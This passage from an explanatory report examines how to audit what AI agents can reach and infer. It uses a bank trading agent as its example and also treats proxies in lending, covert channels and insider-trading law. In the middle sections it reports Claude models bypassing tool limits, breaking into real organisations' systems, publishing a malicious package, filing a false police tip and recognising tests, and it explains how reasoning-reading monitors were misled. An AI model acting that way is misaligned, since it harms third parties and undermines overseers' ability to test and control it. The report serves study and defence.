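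Memory carries information from one step or task to the next, and it can matter even more. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays turn-based puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort the testers allowed.

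| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November 2026 a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That was less than 8 points above the previous best standard score, while the adapter added about 30 points. An auditor who used only the standard set-up would have badly underestimated both models.

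The better set-up is also harder to audit. ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as "opaque", so an auditor might be able to log it but not read it. Even readable notes may need decoding, because GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the state of each game.

### What a system can do now and what it could reach

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish three sets of capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any access it might need. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the access it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further access it could get for itself. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is among its reachable capabilities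 but not its contextual ones.

Some permissions extend what a system can reach much further than others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites email, which lets a system communicate with people, and managing cloud accounts and credentials, which could let it expand its own permissions. An auditor can learn little about what an agent can do from a list of its current tools if one of those tools can grant it others.

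A test result therefore applies only to the set of tools available in the test. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of any proposed change to a system's access, and a new audit when its standing prompt or document store changes. A model with no hacking skills might learn some from a software manual added to its prompt. An auditor can check a fixed document store once, but a store that grows while the system runs needs constant checking. The bank would struggle to repeat its tests every morning when new research notes arrive. It could instead set a rule for which kinds of document may enter the store, and repeat the tests when it changes that rule.

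A tool's name is also a poor guide to what it does. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends governing agents by capability instead of by tool, noting that a single GitHub connection can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. If a supplier adds a function to such a connection, the bank's audit is out of date even though its list of tools hasn't changed.

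Testing each tool separately isn't enough, because two harmless tools can be harmful together. Six tools make 64 possible sets, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a way to avoid testing them all. It proves that every safe route to a new capability starts with a capability one step beyond what the system can already reach. An auditor could check those capabilities, then repeat the check after each addition. But the proof assumes complete knowledge of which capabilities lead to which others, and for a language model that is largely what the auditor is trying to discover.

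### Granting access in steps

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, time or further training. An auditor testing for the worst case should give the model generous access, even though the bank should give it only what the job requires. Both can learn what they need by adding tools one at a time and measuring the effect of each.

Suppose the bank builds 400 test cases in a sealed copy of its systems. Each case has two invented companies, and the agent has to say which one is about to receive a bid. Guessing gets 50% right on average, and with 400 cases any score between 45% and 55% could easily be luck. The results below are invented.

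| What the agent can use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No tools | 50% |
| Price feed | 52% |
| Price feed and code | 60% |
| Price feed, code and research notes | 61% |
| Price feed, code, research notes and calendar | 93% |
| Price feed, code and calendar | 62% |

Once the agent can run code, it finds some signs of a bid in the market prices, which the bank may consider legitimate analysis. The jump to 93% depends on both the calendar and the research notes, since the last row shows that the calendar adds almost nothing without the notes. As with "Project Heron", one source has the code names and the other has the meetings. If the bank had stopped after the fifth row, it would not have learned that it could allow either source but not both.

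The agent needs the research notes for its work, so the bank permits those and blocks the calendar. Allowing both in separate tasks would not be safe if the agent had a memory. It could save a code name on Monday and look it up in the calendar on Tuesday, unless the labels on tool results carried over to what it saved.

As in any test of behaviour, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, and a better prompt might have raised the 61%. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to estimate a rough upper bound on what prompts alone could achieve, so the bank could train a copy of the agent on solved cases and repeat the fourth step. Showing what an agent tends to do is harder than showing what it can do, because the auditor needs a representative sample of the situations the agent will meet, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

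A system's release can follow the same steps. Sharkey and colleagues would give it first to trusted evaluators and later to the public, with an audit before each stage. They also suggest that a highly autonomous agent should need a person's permission to go online, spend money, run code or start new copies of itself.

### Tools that a model can replace

Withholding a tool limits an agent only if the agent can't make or find a substitute. An agent that can run code can write its own calculator or statistics package, so withholding those tools achieves little. But it can't recreate the information in the merger desk's calendar by writing code, so withholding tools is a much firmer limit on what an agent knows than on what it can calculate.

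The agent may still find the same facts by another route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models used outside web services to get around the limits of their page-fetching tool, or worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The limits covered only one tool or route, and others remained open on the web. A bank makes the same mistake if it removes the calendar lookup but leaves the agent a general search of the company network.

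A model might also gain tools by persuading people to provide them. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to question it. If it were capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet, so its reachable capabilities might be very large even though its contextual capabilities were small. In that case, withholding tools would reliably limit the system only if the people who can grant access also followed fixed rules.

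### Benchmark answers within reach

An agent with tools may also find the answers to its test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied agents that could search the web while answering three sets of difficult questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark, with the answers, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. When the team blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That would change an overall score by less than half a point, but it could matter when comparing models with close scores. The answers may also be on other sites.

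The answers to a coding test can leak through the files the tester supplies. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, starting from the code as it was before the repair. In *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation* (2025), Jacob Kahn of Meta reported that the test environments also contained later project history, and that some agents had looked up the repair there. He proposed deleting everything dated after the bug report.

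Researchers found both leaks by reading logs of what the agents had searched for and received. They could not have found either from the scores alone, because a copied answer counts the same as one the agent worked out.

### Anthropic's test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models that got into Hugging Face's systems had left their sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

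All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The environments were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told this in their prompts. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier. In the incident whose impact Anthropic considered most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. To publish it, the model had to get an email address and then an account with the package registry. Sharkey and colleagues call capabilities that a model can acquire in this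 way reachable capabilities.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected anything. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the search used an AI agent that overlooked a set of records from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The logs made this search possible, but only months after the damage, which a check of the connection before the first run could have prevented.

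Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It later tested this with a form of counterfactual replay, by altering the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made another model, Claude Opus 4.7, much less likely to continue. A third model had stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

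Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The open connection was the companies' mistake, but a sealed environment would have prevented the harm without revealing these flaws in the models.

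### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and it follows the same rules itself. By default, the environment may connect only to the model. Testers should first have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision. They should also check that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside the permitted area.

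The prompt has to state which systems the model may use as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The testers should also monitor network activity live and end any run that goes beyond the permitted systems.

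Watching the network has an advantage over reading the model's reasoning, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents. The type that reads the reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The monitors that can block actions during a run caught these behaviours reliably.

Both companies have built tests based on the incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's failed exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did better in these tests, but a zero rate in simulation doesn't make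 it safe to leave a connection open.

### When the web is open on purpose

Verifying that a test environment is sealed off from the internet doesn't help if the test needs internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access in a cybersecurity test, so the limits on what it did online depended on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic says the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live web.

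The cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October also involved real websites, some run by US government agencies. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about a murder. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

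Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This removes the risk to other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic. If customers will let an agent browse the web, results from a sealed environment don't cover the tools it will have. Testers could copy websites into the environment, though copies omit much of what an agent would find on the live web.

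The bank has an easier problem, because its agent needs live prices but doesn't need to browse. During tests, the bank could supply prices through a one-way feed and send the agent's orders to a simulated exchange. The agent would then get current prices but couldn't request other information or affect the real market.

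## How withheld information still reaches a model

Even if the bank controls every document, feed and tool, its agent can still infer the bid from data it is allowed to use, or learn of it through a side channel. Such inference is well studied in lending, because US law has long required lenders to ignore certain facts about their customers.

### Removing race from a lending model

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, marital status and several other traits. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that lenders using machine learning can't prevent discrimination just by deleting these traits from the data, because the remaining data reveal the traits anyway.

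Gillis built a hypothetical lender from real mortgage applications in the Boston area, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. The data didn't show who later defaulted, so she simulated the defaults. An algorithm learned from 2,000 borrowers and predicted the risk of 2,000 others. It never received anyone's race, yet it rated minority applicants as riskier on the whole than white ones. When she also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but didn't close. Part of the narrowing occurred only because the algorithm had fewer variables to tell borrowers apart.

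Removing the variables most closely correlated with a trait fails to hide it, because other variables can reveal it in combination. Suppose a person has the trait exactly when their answers to two yes-or-no questions match. Neither answer alone helps predict the trait, so a check of one variable at a time would pass both, even though the two together reveal it completely.

Gillis also measured how well the other data could predict a deleted trait. Her measure, the AUC, is the chance that a predictor ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The AUC was 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. The loan data was also better than zip codes, the textbook proxy for race, at predicting whether a borrower was Black.

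The predictions of age and marital status are stronger evidence than the gap in risk, because they don't depend on the simulated defaults. Gillis based those defaults on a model of which applications lenders had rejected, so the gap may partly reflect the judgements of past loan officers.

Training doesn't push a model to reconstruct a trait that doesn't help its predictions. Race may help predict default only because it is correlated with something the lender can't see, such as wealth, and then better data on wealth make race less useful. But age may affect the risk of default directly, in which case better data make age easier to infer. The takeover bid is like age in this respect, because knowing about it would be very useful to an agent trained to make profits.

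Deleting a trait can even widen the gap between groups, as Gillis shows with an example about college. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 applicants, 50 would repay a loan. Of those 50, 40 of the white applicants went to college but only 20 of the minority applicants did, because colleges discriminated against them. None of the applicants who wouldn't repay went to college. Of the 140 applicants who didn't go to college, 40 would repay, so a model that doesn't use race gives each of them a 29% chance of repaying. It therefore predicts that 57 white applicants and 43 minority applicants will repay, while a model that uses race correctly predicts 50 in each group.

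### Race in an X-ray, age in a letter

People are poor judges of what data reveal. Radiologists widely believe they can't tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from hospitals whose data weren't used in training, the models' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

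The team looked for an explanation of how the models identified race and didn't find one. Models given age, sex, disease and body build instead of the images scored only about 0.65 at the same task. Removing bone density information from the images made little difference. Models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, and they did better than chance even with images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. A hospital that wanted to hide race from a diagnostic model would therefore have no obvious part of the image to cover.

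Ordinary text can give away personal traits too. A loan applicant might explain that she missed a payment in the month her state pension started. The form has no box for age, but a language model that reads her letter can estimate it. Software could delete that sentence, but a school's name, an old job title and a remark about grandchildren might together reveal her age just as well. A lender that lets a language model read letters and emails therefore gives it many more proxies than Gillis's 40 variables contained.

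### How to test for proxies

An auditor can test for proxies by training a predictor to infer the withheld fact from the permitted data. For the bank, the permitted data are the contexts in the agent's input log, and the compliance department knows on which past days a bid was being prepared. The auditor trains the predictor on some of the deals and tests it on others. Each deal has to stay entirely in one group, because otherwise the predictor could score well by learning the names of the companies involved instead of any general clue.

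A high score may have an innocent cause, such as unusual trading that anyone could see. The auditor can check by training another predictor on public data alone. If the public-data predictor scores 0.62 and the predictor with the agent's full context scores 0.85, the bank's own systems are probably leaking. Removing inputs one at a time, then in pairs, would help find the source. The predictor has to stay with the compliance department, because the trading desk could use it to detect takeovers.

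A low score is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one method, with one set of examples, didn't find the fact. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, who tried to predict race from 1,296 chest X-rays and got an AUC of only 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). An auditor who relied on that result might have concluded that X-rays reveal little about race. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way the earlier team trained its model reduced the score, though they couldn't get the data to check. The bank's agent may be far more capable than the auditor's predictor, and the agent's next version may be even more capable.

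A model can also infer withheld information from patterns that don't hold elsewhere. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well. To predict race, the models seem to have relied on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the training data. Such a proxy still reveals withheld information where it works, but an auditor can't assume that a proxy found at one bank will exist at another.

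Even a very good predictor shows only that the fact is available, not that the lender's or the bank's model uses it.

### The case for input rules

Rules about inputs have advantages, some of which Gillis acknowledges. A company can guarantee that its algorithm never receives race as a variable, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant can hardly prove that they ignored the applicant's race. If the company documents the inputs, a regulator can check this easily and get a clear answer. Input rules may also reduce harm without eliminating it, as the narrower gap in Gillis's simulation suggests.

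Some scholars want to tighten the rules on inputs rather than abandon them. Gillis describes a test by Bartlett and colleagues that splits each variable into a part that predicts repayment and a part that doesn't. If the second part is correlated with a protected trait, the lender may not use the variable. The test would remove variables that burden one group without improving the predictions, but it could still miss traits that only a combination of variables reveals.

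Another proposal is to allow only variables on an approved list. Gillis objects that traditional variables already favour some groups. A credit score may include mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, which leaves out evidence that would help many minority applicants. Adding rental history could make predictions fairer and more accurate, but a fixed list might exclude it. She would rather have regulators test the prices an algorithm gives different groups.

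Testing prices is the better way to find out whether a lender treats similar borrowers alike, but the bank's regulator couldn't use it to find out whether the bid reached the agent.

Federal lending policy has moved away from testing outcomes. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change ended liability for disparate impact, meaning policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It also limited programmes that offer credit to disadvantaged groups and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. By June the bureau was withdrawing older guidance that it considered outdated after the change (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). Berry (2026) reported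 in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association, represented by Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, asked a federal court to stop the changes to Regulation B. This is the second suit against the changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Unless the courts intervene, a lender that removes race from its data but keeps the proxies probably faces little risk of action by these two agencies, as long as it didn't choose the proxies in order to discriminate.

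### Lampson's confinement problem

An agent can learn a secret through a side channel without inferring it from any document it's allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this problem for programs that leak data on purpose. A customer gives private data to a program that someone else owns, and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could hide information in the bill it sends, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program notices the machine slowing down.

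In one of Lampson's examples, two programs communicate using only error messages. The computer blocks writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. A program that can only read the file can still send a signal by opening or closing it, because a second program that tries to write to the file gets an error only if the first has it open. Each attempt carries one bit. With two more files to keep the programs in step, the first can send the second a message of any length.

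Lampson called a route a covert channel if nobody intended it to carry information, such as the computer's speed. The term now usually implies that a program is sending information deliberately, whereas a side channel can leak by accident. The bank has to consider both. The merger desk's agent probably won't deliberately send information to the trading agent, but its work leaves traces that could still inform it.

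| Side channel | How the trading agent could learn of the bid | How the bank could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Approval of an order takes longer when a person has to review it | Send every reply after the same delay |
| Shared cache | A rented model responds faster to text that the merger desk has recently sent | Give each desk its own cache |
| Metadata | A search lists a locked folder with the rival's name on it | Hide the names, sizes and dates of files the agent can't open |
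| Error messages | The document store replies "access denied" for a real file and "not found" for an imaginary one | Send the same reply in both cases |
| Messages from other agents | A shared scheduling agent mentions that the merger lawyers are busy all week | Apply the merger desk's restrictions to every agent that works for it |

A language model has no clock, so it can use the timing routes only if its software shows it the times or lets it run code that measures them. Input logs should also include error messages, because an auditor who reads only the documents would miss most of the leaks in the table.

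Lampson proposed several rules for confining a program. It must keep no memory between tasks. Any other program it calls must either be trusted or be under the same restrictions, which is why the table includes its last row. And the customer, not the program, must determine everything that outsiders can observe, such as the size of the bill. Similarly, the bank could make every approval take exactly one minute, whether or not a bid exists. But Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and a bank's network is much more complex.

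An easier option is to accept a leak but limit how much information it can carry. Suppose one yes-or-no signal a day can cross the barrier. A merger contract of 100,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take almost 2,200 years to get through. The offer price, if there are 1,024 possibilities, would take ten days. The existence of the bid could get through on the first day. A limit on capacity therefore protects long documents well but does almost nothing to hide the existence of the bid, which is the most useful fact for the trading agent.

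### Leaks out of language-model services

Lampson wanted to stop information from getting out of a program, whereas the bank's regulator wants to know what got into one. A leak from the merger desk's systems reaches the trading agent only if the agent can observe it. Most studies that measure leaks in language models look at leaks out of the model, where an outsider learns what someone else has asked it.

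Shared caches are one way withheld information can leak. A model has to do a lot of calculation on a long prompt before it can reply. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that providers save the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. The reply then starts sooner, so someone who measures the delay can tell whether a prompt with that beginning is in the cache. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers by Gu and colleagues, who detected caching at eight and found that seven of those shared the cache between users. Providers may have changed their systems since, but a bank that rents one model for both desks should ask whether the desks share a cache.

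Encrypted traffic also leaks information, because chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether size and timing were enough to identify a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the size and timing data. When tested on new versions of the question, the classifiers scored above 98% for 17 of the models, on a measure where 100% is perfect.

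McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The evidence that the topic leaks is strong, but the experiment is too small to establish that someone could reliably pick out such rare conversations. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 3,900. That would produce two or three false alarms for every 10,000 conversations, far more than the number of correct detections.

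In tests, adding random padding, sending several words at a time and inserting fake pieces each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

An eavesdropper who only listens leaves nothing in the bank's logs. Lampson also noticed that customers will usually see no sign that their program is leaking, whereas if it gives wrong answers, they have those answers as evidence. A leak into the trading agent is easier to investigate, because the bank can record everything the agent receives.

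### When a model recognises a test

Auditors need to hide whether a task is a test, because a model that can detect a test might behave better than usual. They have to keep this information out of the prompt, the files and the tools, but indirect clues are easy to overlook. Invented companies may have implausible names, a test mailbox may contain no junk mail, and a simulated colleague may reply within a second at three in the morning.

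The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had little success in hiding from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model could reach the same figure without being sure it was being tested, or by raising the question in every conversation, including real ones. But the test rarely shows how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this possibility.

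Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful actions. If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs and might have behaved well for that reason. Only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they can rule out only rates above about 7%, a limit more than 20 times higher. Even this assumes that the model had no unspoken suspicions in those 40 runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

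Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's recognition that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools examined each test of Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored it. In 43% of the tests, the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. These numbers aren't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected its actions. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

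A model that recognises a test could behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. But a model that thinks its surroundings aren't real may also be more reckless, as Anthropic's models were when they broke into real companies' systems and treated them as part of an exercise. A harmful action in a test that the model has recognised is therefore still a warning, though the model may do the same less often in ordinary use.

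Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of the AISI cybersecurity test with open internet access. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. If the models could tell, good results alone can't show that training improved their behaviour.

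An auditor can look for the clues as for any other proxy, by training a predictor to distinguish test cases from real ones. If the predictor scores well, the test needs improving, but even if it scores poorly, a more capable model might still recognise the test. The auditor can also run each case twice, once unchanged and once with an added line identifying it as a test. Any change in the agent's behaviour shows the direction and size of the effect. If nothing changes, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised the test both times.

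The bank's input log is a better source of realistic tests. The bank could take real contexts from past trading days, insert a hint of an invented bid, and see whether the agent trades on it. Almost everything in the context would then be genuine, so the auditor would have only one forged document to disguise.

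## Insider trading: barriers in banks and for trading models

Banks had information barriers long before they had AI agents, because insider-trading law gives them strong reason to control what their traders know. A trader who knows about a takeover bid can almost always give another reason for buying the shares, such as good results or a low price. A regulator can rarely prove which reason led to the purchase, so a case often depends on whether the trader had the information.

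No US federal statute explicitly bans insider trading. Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that the ban grew out of the general law of fraud. The government must show that someone traded on the basis of inside information and in breach of a duty of trust. The trader may owe that duty to the source of the information, not only to the company whose shares they trade. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court applied this to a law firm partner who traded on a client's possible takeover bid, although he wasn't working on the deal. The bank in our example owes its client a similar duty.

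### Knowing a secret and using it

US courts disagree about what "on the basis of" means. In *Teicher* (1993), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the government only has to prove "knowing possession", meaning that the trader knew the secret when they traded. In *Adler* (1998), another appeals court required proof that the trader used the secret. Possession created a strong inference of use, which the trader could rebut by showing that the information had no causal connection with the trade. In *Smith*, a criminal case from the same year, a third court also required proof of use but rejected the inference because criminal law doesn't allow such presumptions.

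In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted Rule 10b5-1 to try to settle whether a trader must have used inside information or only known it. The current text, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, requires only that the person was "aware" of the information when they traded. Some appeals courts have continued to require proof that the person used it, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the point. Axelrod and Engelmyer think courts may now give the SEC's definition less weight, because the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

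If the deal memo had reached the bank's agent, the bank could try counterfactual replay under a use standard, to show that the agent would probably have bought the shares without the memo. Replay would be little help under an awareness standard, because the bank would need evidence that the memo never reached the agent.

Axelrod and Engelmyer also describe how AI could help a guilty human trader. Someone with an inside tip could ask a chatbot to analyse the company, get a persuasive case for buying, and claim to have relied on that analysis. The excuse might create reasonable doubt where prosecutors have to prove that the trader used the tip, but it would help little where they only have to prove that the trader knowingly possessed it.

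### The legal defence for firms with barriers

A bank with a merger desk nearly always holds inside information about some company. If the law treated the whole bank as knowing whatever one desk knew, its traders could hardly trade. Rule 10b5-1 therefore gives a firm a defence if it can show that the individual who made the investment decision was not aware of the inside information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to stop such individuals from breaking the law. These policies may keep inside information from traders or restrict trading in any security it concerns.

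The EU's Market Abuse Regulation takes a similar approach. It defines insider dealing as possessing inside information and using it to trade. Article 9 lists situations in which a regulator may not infer use from possession alone. One is when a firm has effective internal arrangements to ensure that neither the "natural person" who made the decision, nor anyone who may have influenced it, had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged or influenced the person who traded on its behalf. A regulator can still find a violation if it establishes that the trade had an illegitimate reason.

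Both defences assume that a person makes the decision. If the bank's agent chooses its own trades and nobody reviews them, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. On a very literal reading, the bank could give its agent the deal memo and argue that no individual who made the decision had seen it. Michael, Griswold and colleagues suggest in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that the SEC would focus on the people who designed, approved and supervised the system. If an employee knowingly gave a trading model access to confidential deal files, the SEC might use that employee's knowledge to build its case. The bank would also struggle to argue that its policies were reasonable.

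Rule 10b5-1 also protects trades under a plan that someone adopted before learning the inside information. The plan may use a computer program to set the amount, price and date of each trade. A fixed formula for buying shares every month could clearly qualify. The case is weaker for an agent that reads new documents and revises its trades, because anyone who influences trades under the plan must be unaware of the inside information. Changing the amount, price or timing of trades ends the plan and starts a new one, so a model update that altered the agent's trades might do the same.

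The two legal systems also differ on which decisions count as insider trading. Under US law, keeping shares because of inside information generally does not count, since nobody has bought or sold anything. The EU regulation covers cancelling or changing an existing order because of inside information. A bank that trades in Europe therefore needs to log the information available to its agent when it cancels orders, as well as when it places them.

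Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. Investment advisers have a similar duty. The SEC can therefore penalise a firm for a weak barrier without proving that anyone misused the information.

### How a bank's barrier works

In 2012 the SEC's staff published a report on information barriers at 19 brokerage firms, which the law firm Proskauer summarised. The SEC had examined six of the largest firms, and the New York Stock Exchange or FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, had examined the other 13. Firms generally divide their business into a private side, which routinely handles inside information, and a public side, which trades, sells and publishes research. The private side usually works in a separate area and may not trade securities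 it has inside information about. Some firms have software that shows deal files only to approved members of the deal team, and some block remote logins and copying to removable drives.

When the private side takes on a deal, it should tell the control room, a compliance team that tracks the firm's inside information. The control room decides whether the information is material and whether to put the company on a list. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2024) includes two kinds of list among the minimum elements of an effective barrier. A restricted list bars people at the firm from trading in the companies on it, but it also hints to them that something may be happening, much like the cut in the agent's trading limit. A watch list is confidential, so compliance staff can check trades in the companies on it without alerting the traders.

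Sometimes a trader or analyst on the public side has to learn a secret to help with a deal. The firm then "wall-crosses" that person, recording that they have the information and treating them as an insider until it becomes public. Some senior managers sit "above the wall" and oversee both sides.

The examiners found problems with almost every part of this arrangement. SEC (2012) reported that people on the two sides often talked informally and left no record. At some firms, an executive could receive inside information from one unit while managing another that could profit from it, with few restrictions. Some firms waited for a formal contract before listing a company, although they already had the information. Others didn't specifically review trades by people they had wall-crossed. Some private-side offices had glass walls that let people see confidential material. Some firms checked the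 names of email senders and recipients but not the contents, and some didn't monitor internal chat rooms.

An AI agent would remove some of these weaknesses, since it doesn't talk to colleagues in person and a recorder can capture everything it reads. But if a human trader has learned of the bid informally and mentions it in a prompt, the agent then has inside information too.

### Did German banks trade on their borrowers' secrets?

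*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, revised July 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether barriers work. It covers German banks that lent to companies and also traded those companies' shares for themselves. Borrowers give their banks a lot of confidential information, and EU law requires barriers to keep it from the banks' traders.

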